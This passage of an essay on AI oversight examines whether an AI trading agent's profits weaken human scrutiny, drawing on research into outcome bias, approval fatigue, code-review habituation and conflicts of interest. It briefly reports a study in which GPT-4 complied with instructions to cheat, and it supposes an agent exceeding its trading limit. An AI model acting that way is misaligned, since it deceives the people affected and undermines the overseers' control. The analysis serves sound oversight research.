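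An experiment with 241 students at Kiel University separated windfalls from winnings more directly. Each student had 8 euros and could spend up to half of it on lottery tickets in each of two rounds. Some received the money on the spot, some had received it a week earlier, and some earned it by filling in questionnaires for about half an hour. Students who had just received the money bought the most tickets, and those who had worked for it bought the fewest. Winning in the first round did not reliably lead students to buy more tickets in the second. In one group that had received the money a week earlier and chosen its first bets in advance, both winners and losers became more cautious.

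An agent's profits resemble both kinds of money, because they come from taking risks but may feel like a windfall to an operator who does little work for them. The Kiel results suggest that this feeling fades. If a week was enough to make students more careful with 8 euros, a firm may regard last year's profits as ordinary savings and only the latest month's as money to play with.

Records of people betting their own money are harder to interpret, because nobody assigned their wins at random. In *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* (2018), Suhonen and Saastamoinen found that horse-race bettors chose riskier bets after winning and mostly spent what they had won. After losing, they bet more cautiously, and some tried to break even with less risky bets. This agrees with Thaler and Johnson about winners, but shows that people who want to recover a loss do not always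 take more risk.

In a casino experiment with 917 customers, those who received free play at the entrance placed smaller bets on average than the others and left having lost less of their own money (Rüdisser, Flepp and Franck, 2016, *Do casinos pay their customers to become risk-averse?*). This is the opposite of what the house money effect predicts. The result is more surprising because free play is a windfall, and windfalls produce the strongest effects in the laboratory.

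Professional traders resemble the people who run trading agents more closely, and the evidence about them conflicts too. Merkle and colleagues cite research in which futures traders who were ahead in the morning took less risk in the afternoon, and a similar study of traders on the Sydney Futures Exchange that found the opposite. A trader protecting a morning's profit might well stop an erratic algorithm sooner than usual.

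### Profits on paper and profits withdrawn

Some of these contradictions may come from the difference between money still in play and money that someone has taken out. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, argued that people avoid risk after a realised loss, one they have paid, but take more risk after the same loss on paper. In his experiment, people could bet up to 2 dollars on each of four rolls of a die, with a one-in-six chance of winning seven times their stake. After the third roll, some settled up in cash, while the others only saw their running total. Among people who had lost all three rolls, those with paper losses raised their bets on the fourth, while those who had paid lowered theirs. The difference between the two changes was 38 cents.

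Merkle and colleagues repeated the experiment with 203 people and looked at winners as well as losers. Winners whose gains were still on paper raised their final bets by 13 cents, while winners who had received their cash lowered theirs by 9 cents. This 22-cent gap was statistically significant, unlike the 16-cent gap among losers. A small group of winners in Imas's original data showed a larger gap. Of twelve people who had won less than the maximum stake, eleven bet no more than they had won, as one would expect if they were playing with house money.

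This suggests that an operator who leaves profits in an agent's account might tolerate more risk than one who withdraws them every month. Once the money is in the firm's savings, the agent's profits start again from zero, and the firm regards any loss as a loss of its own money.

But the prediction fails for the kind of gamble most like running an agent with a hidden risk of a rare, large loss. The die game usually costs the player a little and occasionally pays a lot, but Merkle and colleagues also tested a lottery with a five-in-six chance of a 40 per cent profit and a one-in-six chance of losing the stake. Among the 134 people who were ahead after three rounds, the average bet did not change, whether or not they had received their winnings. An even lottery produced no significant effect either. A single loss in these lotteries can use up most of a player's winnings, so being ahead is less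 reassuring.

That is only a limited test of what happens with an agent. The players were already betting about 1.60 of a possible 2 euros, so they had little room to bet more, and they knew the exact odds. They also could not lose more than their stake, whereas a tail loss would cost the trading firm many times its past profits.

Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, also studied gambles with frequent gains and rare larger losses, and found that people did take more risk after a gain and less after a loss. It made little difference whether the money was on paper or paid out. If Nielsen is right, profits would still affect an operator's appetite for risk after they were withdrawn, and if the result of Merkle and colleagues is the better guide, profits may not affect it at all. Either way, there is little support for monthly withdrawals as a safeguard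 for an agent of this kind.

A withdrawal might also be too abstract to work. In online versions of Imas's experiment, participants typed the word "closed" instead of handling cash. The effect appeared in the original design, but small changes to how the experimenters described the last round could change its direction. A monthly transfer between two of a firm's bank accounts is more like typing a word than receiving cash.

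### Are gains special?

People may persist with a risky course because it has gone badly. In *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked business students to allocate a fictional company's research money between its divisions. Students who had themselves chosen a division that then did poorly gave it about 13 million of the next 20 million dollars, compared with about 9 million from those whose choice had done well. Staw attributed this pattern, called escalation of commitment, to a need to justify the earlier decision.

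Staw's explanation doesn't account for an operator persisting with a profitable agent, because she has nothing to justify. If anything, his experiment suggests that the owner of a losing agent would find it harder to stop. Some people do keep a losing system running in the hope of recovering their money. To show that only operators of profitable agents are reluctant to intervene, a study would therefore need to compare them with both operators who had lost money and those who had broken even.

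Whether people take more risk after gains or after losses may depend on how they group their decisions. *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* (Schneider, Kauffman and Ranieri, 2016) describes an earlier experiment by Weber and Zuchel, which found slightly more risk-taking after gains when the choices looked like a two-stage bet. When people saw the choices as parts of a portfolio, they were more likely to take risks after losses. A trading firm could describe its agent's trades as either a series of bets or a portfolio.

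Schneider and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of earning money from that of winning bets, since a gambler who wins both gets richer and feels lucky. They gave students a series of hypothetical gambles in which everyone got the better outcome about half the time. Most of the gambles offered only gains for some students and only losses for others. On a set of mixed gambles given to both groups, the students with mostly gains took less risk and those with mostly losses took more. They cite investment experiments by Huber with a similar pattern, in which people bet a larger share of their money when they were more likely to win, but a smaller share as their earnings grew.

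If that distinction holds for agents, the frequency of an agent's gains could matter more than their total. An agent that makes a small profit on nineteen days out of twenty might embolden its overseer more than one that earns the same sum in a single week. Frequent small gains are also typical of strategies that carry a hidden risk of a rare, large loss.

After an agent's first serious loss, both its past gains and the loss itself could encourage people to keep it running. Suppose the trading firm's agent loses 300,000 dollars in January after earning 1.4 million over the previous fourteen months. A partner who counts from the day the agent started is still 1.1 million ahead, and those gains could encourage them to continue. A colleague who counts from 1 January is 300,000 behind and may want to keep the agent running until it breaks even.

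People may take less risk after a large loss that they have to pay. Meier, Flepp and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of paper versus realized losses on subsequent risk-taking*, found that casino customers took less risk on later visits after comparatively large realised losses, but not after small ones. A loss in an agent's account might have less effect until somebody has to pay it.

### Judging a decision by its result

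In the cases discussed so far, people knew how much risk they were taking. An overseer has the harder task of judging how much risk there is, and good results can mislead her even if her willingness to take risks stays the same.

In five studies reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had undergraduates read about medical decisions and monetary gambles and how each had turned out. In one case, a surgeon decided to perform a heart operation with a known chance of killing the patient. The students knew everything the surgeon had known, so they could learn nothing more from the result about whether the decision was sensible. They still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision had turned out well. Depending on the study, they also rated the decision-maker as more competent or were more willing to let that person decide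 for them.

When Baron and Hershey asked, students generally said that they should not consider the result. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first of these studies in 2023 with 692 online participants and a preregistered design. They found the bias again, even among people who said that outcomes should not matter. The bias is therefore much better established than the house money effect, although participants only rated written descriptions of decisions and lost nothing if they judged them badly.

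An overseer who leaves an agent alone shows something close to a willingness to let someone else decide. Suppose the trading firm's overseer writes to the developer about the unexplained purchases and lets the agent run until Friday, by which time the new positions have made 40,000 dollars. The log entry is as puzzling as it was on Monday, but the profit will probably make the agent's decision seem shrewder and her decision to wait seem wiser. It may then take a stranger entry to make her act.

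Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, she does not have all the relevant information. A profitable trade is some evidence that the agent found a real pattern, so she would be right to become slightly more confident in it. She shows outcome bias when she gives one lucky week as much weight as a long record, or treats a profit as an explanation for the log entry.

Results can also make a sensible pause look foolish. In Baron and Hershey's gambles, people rated a choice more highly if the rejected option had turned out badly, and less highly if it had turned out well. An overseer who pauses a trading agent can look up the market price a week later and calculate what the agent would have made. If the price has fallen, the pause will look like good judgement. But if the agent would have made 40,000 dollars, her colleagues may think she made a mistake, even if the inspection was justified by what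 she knew at the time.

Outcomes also affect moral judgements. *No Harm, No Foul* (2008), by Francesca Gino, Don Moore and Max Bazerman, describes a drug researcher who needs more data to meet a deadline. In one version, he puts back four patients he had excluded on technical grounds, and the drug later kills six people. In the other, he invents four patients, and the drug proves safe and profitable. Readers judged the researcher more harshly in the first version. Other readers, who saw the stories without their endings, thought inventing the data was worse.

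Harvard has since concluded that Gino committed research misconduct in four papers, and it revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies wrongdoing. *No Harm, No Foul* is not one of the four, but Baron and Hershey's work is a safer basis for conclusions about overseers.

If the finding about the drug researcher is sound, it matters most when an agent makes money by breaking a rule. An agent that exceeds its trading limit shows the same fault whether it earns or loses $50,000, but the firm is more likely to treat the loss as a reason to restrict the agent and the profit as a reason to raise the limit.

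### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. It should worry an overseer, because it reveals a danger before a disaster happens. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), found that people often see near misses as successes.

In one study, participants evaluated the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were always the same, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a lucky escape as after a success, and more highly in both cases than after a failure.

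Another study asked people to control a rover on Mars. A storm was forecast, and they could either drive on and risk damaging the rover or stop and lose time. People who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more likely to drive on than people who knew nothing of its history, although both groups had the same information about the chance of damage. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the rover's survival of earlier storms made the danger feel smaller without changing people's estimates of the odds.

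Near misses can make people either less or more cautious. In later experiments about hurricanes, published in 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became less inclined to protect themselves if a past storm had left a house untouched, because they thought of a disaster that did not happen. If they also heard about damage that had only just missed the house, they thought of a disaster that almost happened and became more cautious.

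A trading agent's accounts make it easy to see a near miss as reassuring. If the agent builds up a position of 20 million dollars and sells it at a small profit an hour before the price collapses, the monthly statement shows a gain, perhaps a larger one than usual. Someone would have to look at the size of the position and the later price to see how close the firm came to ruin. An unprofitable agent can have near misses too, but people are more likely to check its trades because its results are poor.

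### From gamblers to overseers

Most people in the house money experiments had to act to take a risk, such as by placing a bet or buying a ticket, and kept their money if they did nothing. An overseer's agent, by contrast, keeps taking risks until she stops it. Past gains could therefore make her less willing to intervene just by weakening her reasons to interrupt the agent, even if they don't make her want to gamble. Experiments in which people place new bets do not measure this effect.

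The gamblers also chose their own bets and usually knew the odds. An overseer has to judge trades that an agent chose, often without knowing how it chose them. Unlike a gambler who knowingly risks her winnings on a fair coin toss, an overseer who misjudges an agent may not realise that she is gambling. Most of the experiments also involved only a few dollars or euros and lasted less than an hour, while an operator might depend on an agent's income for years.

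The Mars rover study is closer to the situation of an agent's operator, because the person in charge could stop a working machine when a forecast warned of danger. The study shows how a history of surviving storms undamaged can affect that decision. But the rover earned nothing, so the study doesn't show whether profits would add to the effect.

Comparing salaried overseers with owners is one way to tell the two explanations apart. If the trading firm's overseer receives the same pay whatever the agent earns, she has no winnings to gamble with, so the house money effect should do little to discourage her from intervening. The firm's owners do have winnings, so the effect should make them more reluctant to intervene than she is. Outcome bias and reassuring near misses could affect all of them, because anyone who reads the monthly results can mistake a lucky trade for a safe one.

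## What happens to scrutiny as an agent's good record grows

After a year without trouble, an overseer may stop reading an agent's logs closely and miss a warning. This is called automation complacency, and researchers studied it in people monitoring other automated systems long before AI agents existed. Most of the evidence about agents comes from programmers, who were the first to use them widely. Programmers see an agent succeed or fail many times a day, but the studies do not record whether they profit from its work.

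Complacency differs from the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. She called that loss an irony of automation because it leaves operators least prepared when a failure requires them to step in. A complacent overseer could start reading the logs properly at any time, but one who has forgotten how futures trading works could read every line and still miss the fault.

### Code reviewers who approve more

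A coding agent can propose a change to a shared program by submitting a pull request, which a human reviewer may approve, send back or comment on. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of such requests from a seven-month period on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten requests, and the researchers divided each person's reviews into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest.

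| Measure | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Some reviews contained comments but no verdict. Among those with a verdict, the share asking for changes fell from 29 to 12 per cent. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52 per cent of reviewers became more approving and 28 per cent became less approving.

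Reviewers approved more of the agents' changes over the period, though the changes did not get smaller and reviewers did not become more lenient in general. In January 2025, reviewers on the same projects approved 37.8 per cent of human-written changes and 30.7 per cent of agents' changes. By June, approval of human-written changes had fallen to 29.1 per cent, about ten points below the rate for agents' changes. The increase for agents was linked to the number of reviews a person had done, and hardly at all to the date.

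Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation for rising approval rates is habituation, in which reviewers with a growing workload approve by reflex after many good experiences. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which the researchers interpret as reduced effort. But reviewers often comment on things they want fixed, so someone who carefully reads better code will also approve more and write less. The study didn't measure the code's quality, and developers updated all four main agents during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

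Better agents would also explain why their code overtook human code. They would less easily explain the effect of reviewers' experience, because an update reaches new and experienced reviewers on the same day. However, reviewers gain experience over the same months that agents improve, so the two effects are hard to separate. People may also learn which jobs to give an agent.

Even a real drop in effort could be reasonable, because inspection stops being worth its cost once suspicion is low enough, as the trading firm's figures showed. Yu and colleagues assume instead that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. Their study is good evidence that people treat agents' code differently as they gain experience, but it cannot establish that they check the code too little.

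A code change also normally has no effect until someone approves it, a safeguard the trading firm lacks because its agent keeps buying until someone stops it. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, possibly because requests sat in a queue, but an unapproved change would normally have no effect during that time.

### From approving steps to watching the work

People who approve fewer of an agent's actions in advance may interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users by default to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of them, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with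 about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

Anthropic explains this as a change of strategy. People who approve every action have little need to interrupt, but once they let the agent run, they have to step in when it goes wrong. The trading firm's overseer might approve each order for the first month, then let the agent trade freely while she watches its positions. Her approvals would fall to zero, but she might be quicker to spot a dangerous pattern across many trades.

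The averages do not show that experienced users are watching in this way, because some people may never look while others interrupt constantly. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns alone. It also lists common reasons for interrupting: in 32 per cent of cases users wanted to supply technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most of these users were trying to get a job done, so their interruptions are weak evidence that they would stop an agent that was producing good results in a suspicious way.

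Experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 averaged several sessions a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it before then.

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent's improvement alone could explain the drop in interventions.

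Monitoring agents works best when people can undo mistakes. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where a programmer can often restore the old file. A trading firm may already own a large position if its overseer steps in a minute late.

Some of the checking also passes to the agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. That helps if the agent recognises its own uncertainty, but it may not pause over a strategy whose tail risk it has not detected.

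### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many requests for permission may stop paying attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accept 93 per cent of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presented a plan instead, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. Reviewing a plan moves oversight from single steps to the overall strategy, which is usually where users most want to exercise judgement, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*.

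Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate proves little by itself. A more informative experiment, with 1,053 paid testers, replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no real effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

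Safer commands cannot explain that decline, because every tester faced a dangerous one. This makes the experiment a better test of falling scrutiny than the code-review study. However, Anthropic doesn't say that it placed the dangerous request at random, so people who saw it late in a session may have differed from the others, perhaps by clicking faster. Fatigue was also the smaller part of the problem, since about 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They were working in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects.

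Anthropic published these results to support a product, auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most requests for permission. The company also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands, however long the session had lasted.

Approval fatigue depends on how often an agent asks for permission, so an unprofitable agent could cause it as easily as a profitable one. The trading firm's overseer faces a different danger because her agent never asks for permission, and she has to decide for herself when and what to check.

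### What overseers check

People can spend time checking an agent's work without finding out whether it is sound. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave each of 36 programmers six short tasks to do with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a fault that the tests missed. The programmers were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

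Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with a recorded outcome. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the required tests, but much of it was too general. For example, in one task the agent's code had to add up a customer's charges, and it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise what it meant.

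Participants rarely realized they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a hidden fault in place, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. One said they had assumed the solution was correct once the tests passed. An overseer could treat monthly profits the same way, but a hidden tail risk rarely shows up in the accounts, so checking them again is no more useful than rerunning the same example.

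The study also offers weak evidence that success quickly restores trust. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with failed tests, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. However, those 11 cases came from only six people, and over the whole experiment participants were about as likely to fix a hidden fault before they had seen failed tests as afterwards.

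Feedback may have had a larger effect. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Practice could explain some of the improvement. The overseer of a trading agent may never get such feedback, because a fault that has not yet caused a loss does not show up in the results.

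### Deference without a track record

People may defer to an AI system before it has built up any record. In an experiment reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a grade of 5 out of 10 for a piece of student work. The work had either four right answers out of five, which deserved an 8, or one, which deserved a 2. A list marked each answer as right or wrong, so the correct grade was easy to work out. The experimenters told a random half of the teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and the rest that it came from an AI system.

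When the original grade was too harsh, teachers' new grades were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.58 points if they thought the AI system had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the original grade was too generous, the label made no reliable difference.

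The teachers therefore did not defer to AI in general. Goulas and colleagues suggest that they accepted a harsh grade because they saw the AI grader as competent. That explanation is doubtful, because the paper also reports that teachers rated it as less able than the human grader, whether the grade was harsh or generous. The teachers gave these ratings only after they had chosen a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice.

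The teachers had no money at stake in whether they corrected the grade, so the experiment shows that people can be reluctant to overrule an AI system even without a financial motive. The overseer at the trading firm is in a very different position, with months of results to go on and no list of right answers.

### Oversight and lost skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents weaken their overseers' skills in the way Bainbridge described. An agent also produces plans and actions faster than a person can review them, so overseers take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. If developers then train new agents on these overseers' feedback, poor oversight could affect those agents too.

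Much of their evidence about lost skill comes from chatbots, older automation and developers' accounts of their own work. The results of Dissanayake and colleagues support one part of the argument, that oversight depends on skill. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17 per cent, although one group had only seven people and the other six. If using AI agents had already reduced participants' skill, we would expect those with more experience of agents to be worse at finding faults than those with less. They were not, but a single session with 36 people could easily miss a gradual loss.

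Profits could speed up any such loss. A firm that earns well from an agent has reason to give it more of the trading and employ fewer people who know how to trade, which would make measures such as rotating overseers harder to staff.

### How profits could add to complacency

Profitable agents also stay in use for longer. If an agent had lost money for three months, the trading firm might well have shut it down before its overseer became complacent. Profits could therefore reduce scrutiny without changing anyone's motives, by keeping an agent running until people stop looking closely. This would be as likely to happen with a salaried overseer as with an owner.

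None of these studies varied what the overseer earned, so it is unknown whether money has any further effect on scrutiny. They compared people who differed in experience, in whether they had just seen an agent succeed or fail, or in which labels they had seen. Goulas and colleagues offered to donate €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, whatever grade the teacher chose.

The experiment with dangerous commands would be easy to adapt. Before the dangerous request appeared, half of the testers could receive a bonus for the work the agent had already finished, and the other half an equal sum they knew was unrelated to the agent. If the first group approved more dangerous commands, past gains would be reducing scrutiny beyond the effect of habit. Promising a bonus for future work would instead test the effect of the cost of pausing, because a tester who refused a command might lose money.

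## How a share in the profits biases an overseer's judgement

An overseer who gets a share of an agent's profits has a conflict of interest, because she is supposed to judge the agent impartially but has a financial reason to hope it is sound. She may give in to the conflict knowingly, but she may also reason her way to the conclusion she wants and sincerely believe it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

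A share in the profits could bias the overseer at several points as she investigates the unexplained log entry at the hypothetical trading firm. She could look for data that would justify the agent's purchases, or for data that would show they make no sense. If she finds a faint price pattern, she could take it for the agent's reason or for a coincidence. She could then close the log, or check whether the same pattern appears in markets where the agent bought nothing. Each choice is defensible on its own, so she could favour the profitable answer every time without lying.

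### Judging after taking sides

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can put a bias aside when they have a financial reason to. They put 112 people in groups of four, in which a buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated the price of a company. The advisers first gave their clients an opinion on the company's value. Each adviser then gave the experimenters a private estimate, which was supposed to be as impartial as possible, and earned $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, although they had all read the same documents.

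The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but they underestimated by how much. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. Advisers could bet on the accuracy of their estimates, and those who did were no closer to the experts' figure than those who didn't.

Moore and colleagues also varied how the advisers were paid. Some received a flat 9 dollars, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on the client to reward them with further business. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates, and advisers on a flat fee were biased too. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a profit share biases an overseer, because the experiment had just 56 advisers, spread across six combinations of role and pay, and could easily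 have missed a moderate effect. The researchers suggest that people who take a side for money can explain their behaviour to themselves by pointing to the money, while people without that excuse may come to believe what they said.

Professionals showed a smaller bias. In another experiment, auditors from a large accounting firm read five cases in which a company's accounts were open to question. Those who imagined the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. Nobody paid them to approve the accounts, and the title of their consent form, "Auditor independence and bias", gave them reason to be careful.

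An overseer on a flat salary may therefore still be biased. If the trading firm's overseer also writes a monthly letter assuring clients that the agent's trades are sound, she is in much the same position as the advisers. The comparison is weaker for an overseer who has never had to defend the agent, because every adviser had spoken for one side before giving a private estimate.

### Explanations that people would rather not see

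A financial interest can also affect which evidence people look for. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied people who made lending decisions using an AI system's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations.

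This avoidance faded when the experimenter presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. Participants seem to have avoided the explanations because reading them might have forced a choice between their bonus and their conscience. An overseer could do the same by reading the trading agent's monthly results and skipping the log that shows how it made the money. The temptation would be greatest if she suspected something improper, such as trades that exploited the firm's own clients. She would have less reason to avoid learning about a hidden tail risk if she stood to bear part of the loss.

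People sometimes neglect explanations without any guilty motive. In a second experiment, Chan found that people undervalued explanations even when these would have made their decisions more accurate.

Chan's experiment is closer to the trading firm's situation than the other experiments on pay and AI, because participants could profit from an AI system's recommendations and could also override them. But they were judging loans and had no running agent to stop. Their bonuses also depended on future repayments, so the experiment is more relevant to income an overseer would give up by intervening than to income she has already received.

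Paying people for accuracy instead of profit can make them defer less to AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), offering participants money for correct answers made them more likely to override an AI system's advice.

### Loan officers who let more risk through

Loan officers, like overseers, have to decide whether a doubtful case is too risky to allow. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) recruited 206 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with about ten years' experience. The officers reviewed real applications from small businesses for loans whose outcomes the researchers already knew. For each session, the researchers randomly assigned each officer one of several pay schemes.

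The basic scheme paid an officer 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for refusing an application. An approval bonus scheme paid 20 rupees for every approval, even if the borrower defaulted, and nothing for a refusal. A reward-and-penalty scheme paid 50 rupees for approving a loan that was repaid and deducted 100 for approving one that defaulted.

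| Pay scheme | Refusals of loans that borrowers repaid | Refusals of loans that defaulted | Refusals of applications the bank had rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 22% | 28% | 51% |
| Approval bonus | 13% | 19% | 29% |
| Reward and penalty | 25% | 39% | 48% |

Officers on the approval bonus refused fewer applications of every kind. They still told good loans from bad about as well, refusing bad loans more often than good ones by 6 percentage points, the same gap as under the basic scheme. In signal detection terms, the bonus changed their criterion but barely changed their sensitivity. The table shows simple averages. After adjusting for other differences, Cole and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised approvals by about 8 percentage points.

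It is less clear whether the officers came to believe that the loans were safer. They gave each application a risk rating, which did not affect their pay. Comparing different officers, Cole and colleagues found that those on the approval bonus gave more favourable ratings, and concluded that pay distorts how people perceive risk. But the effect on the overall rating falls from 0.145 standard deviations to 0.006 when the analysis compares the same officers under different schemes and allows for differences between loans. The most likely interpretation is that officers saw the same risks but approved more of the risky loans.

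In about half of the sessions, officers had to pay 3 rupees for each additional section of an application they wanted to read. Officers on the reward-and-penalty scheme read about one more section than those on the basic scheme, while the approval bonus made no significant difference to how far officers searched for problems.

Officers on the approval bonus refused 16 per cent of applications, giving up 20 rupees each time, though an officer who cared only about the money would have approved every one without reading it. Cole and colleagues think that concern for their careers or reputations kept officers from approving everything. An overseer with a profit share might likewise still stop an agent that was clearly out of control, but let it run after a warning that would once have made her pause it.

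The approval bonus resembles a share of profits that an overseer would keep even if the agent later caused a disaster, so the experiment is good evidence that such pay can make experienced professionals less willing to step in. However, a loan officer lost the bonus by refusing a loan, just as an overseer loses income by pausing an agent. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the prospect of losing income can make overseers less willing to pause an agent, but it doesn't show whether profits they have already received would have any effect.

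### Inspectors who depend on the people they inspect

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could cause heavy pollution must submit an environmental audit every year, and they normally choose and pay their own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared this arrangement with an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a fifth of these auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

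Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, and nearly three-quarters of their readings were just below it. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59 per cent of the plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

False readings of this kind were about 80 per cent less common at the plants in the new scheme, and those plants also reduced their pollution. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more violations where the plant was not paying them, so the improvement did not come simply from the scheme attracting more honest firms.

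Much of the false reporting was probably deliberate. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors never took all the measurements. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that auditors can become unreliable when they depend on the people they inspect, but poor evidence that this dependence leads to honest misjudgement. The researchers also introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the central pool and how much from the fear of being caught.

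At the trading firm, this problem could also affect the developer, whom the firm would rely on to examine the agent during a pause. A developer who earns a fee for as long as the agent runs has a similar reason to find nothing wrong. Duflo and colleagues' figures imply that auditors under the usual arrangement reported only about a third as many violations as the engineers found. Suppose the developer also caught only a third of unsafe agents. With an initial suspicion of 20 per cent, pausing the agent and restarting it whenever the developer approved would lose the firm about 36,000 dollars on average in the first month, so the firm would do better to keep the agent switched off.

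### Asking an AI system for profit

People who share in an agent's profits may also decide what it should aim for. In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues reported 13 studies in *Nature* on whether people become less honest when they delegate a task to an AI system. The studies had more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In one task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number.

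About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the number themselves. This fell to about 75 per cent when they gave the system explicit rules for which number to report for each roll. When they chose whether to train the system on examples from an honest, a partly dishonest or a completely dishonest player, about half were honest. When they only set a goal, on a seven-point scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, between 12 and 16 per cent were honest. The vagueness of the goal may make cheating easier, because someone who chooses a point in the middle of the scale may not think of it as an instruction to lie.

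These results are about how people instruct an AI system, and apply only loosely to whether they would stop one. Participants chose their instructions before the system had earned them anything, and never had to decide whether to interrupt it after seeing what it did. An operator who has told an agent to maximise profit might prefer not to find out how it does so, but might also find it easy to blame the agent and shut it down, because they never explicitly asked for anything improper.

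The studies also suggest that a company could lose a safeguard by replacing employees with agents. When the researchers gave people written instructions to cheat as much as possible on the die-roll task, 42 per cent complied, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Current agents may behave differently. But an employee's refusal may stop a dishonest plan that no overseer has noticed, whereas if an agent complies, the decision to stop the plan is left to an overseer who may be profiting from it.

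### People who can switch off an investment tool

A search found no experiment in which a person paid from an AI agent's earnings can also stop the agent. Research on automated investment tools comes close, because users keep the profits and can often override the tool or stop using it.

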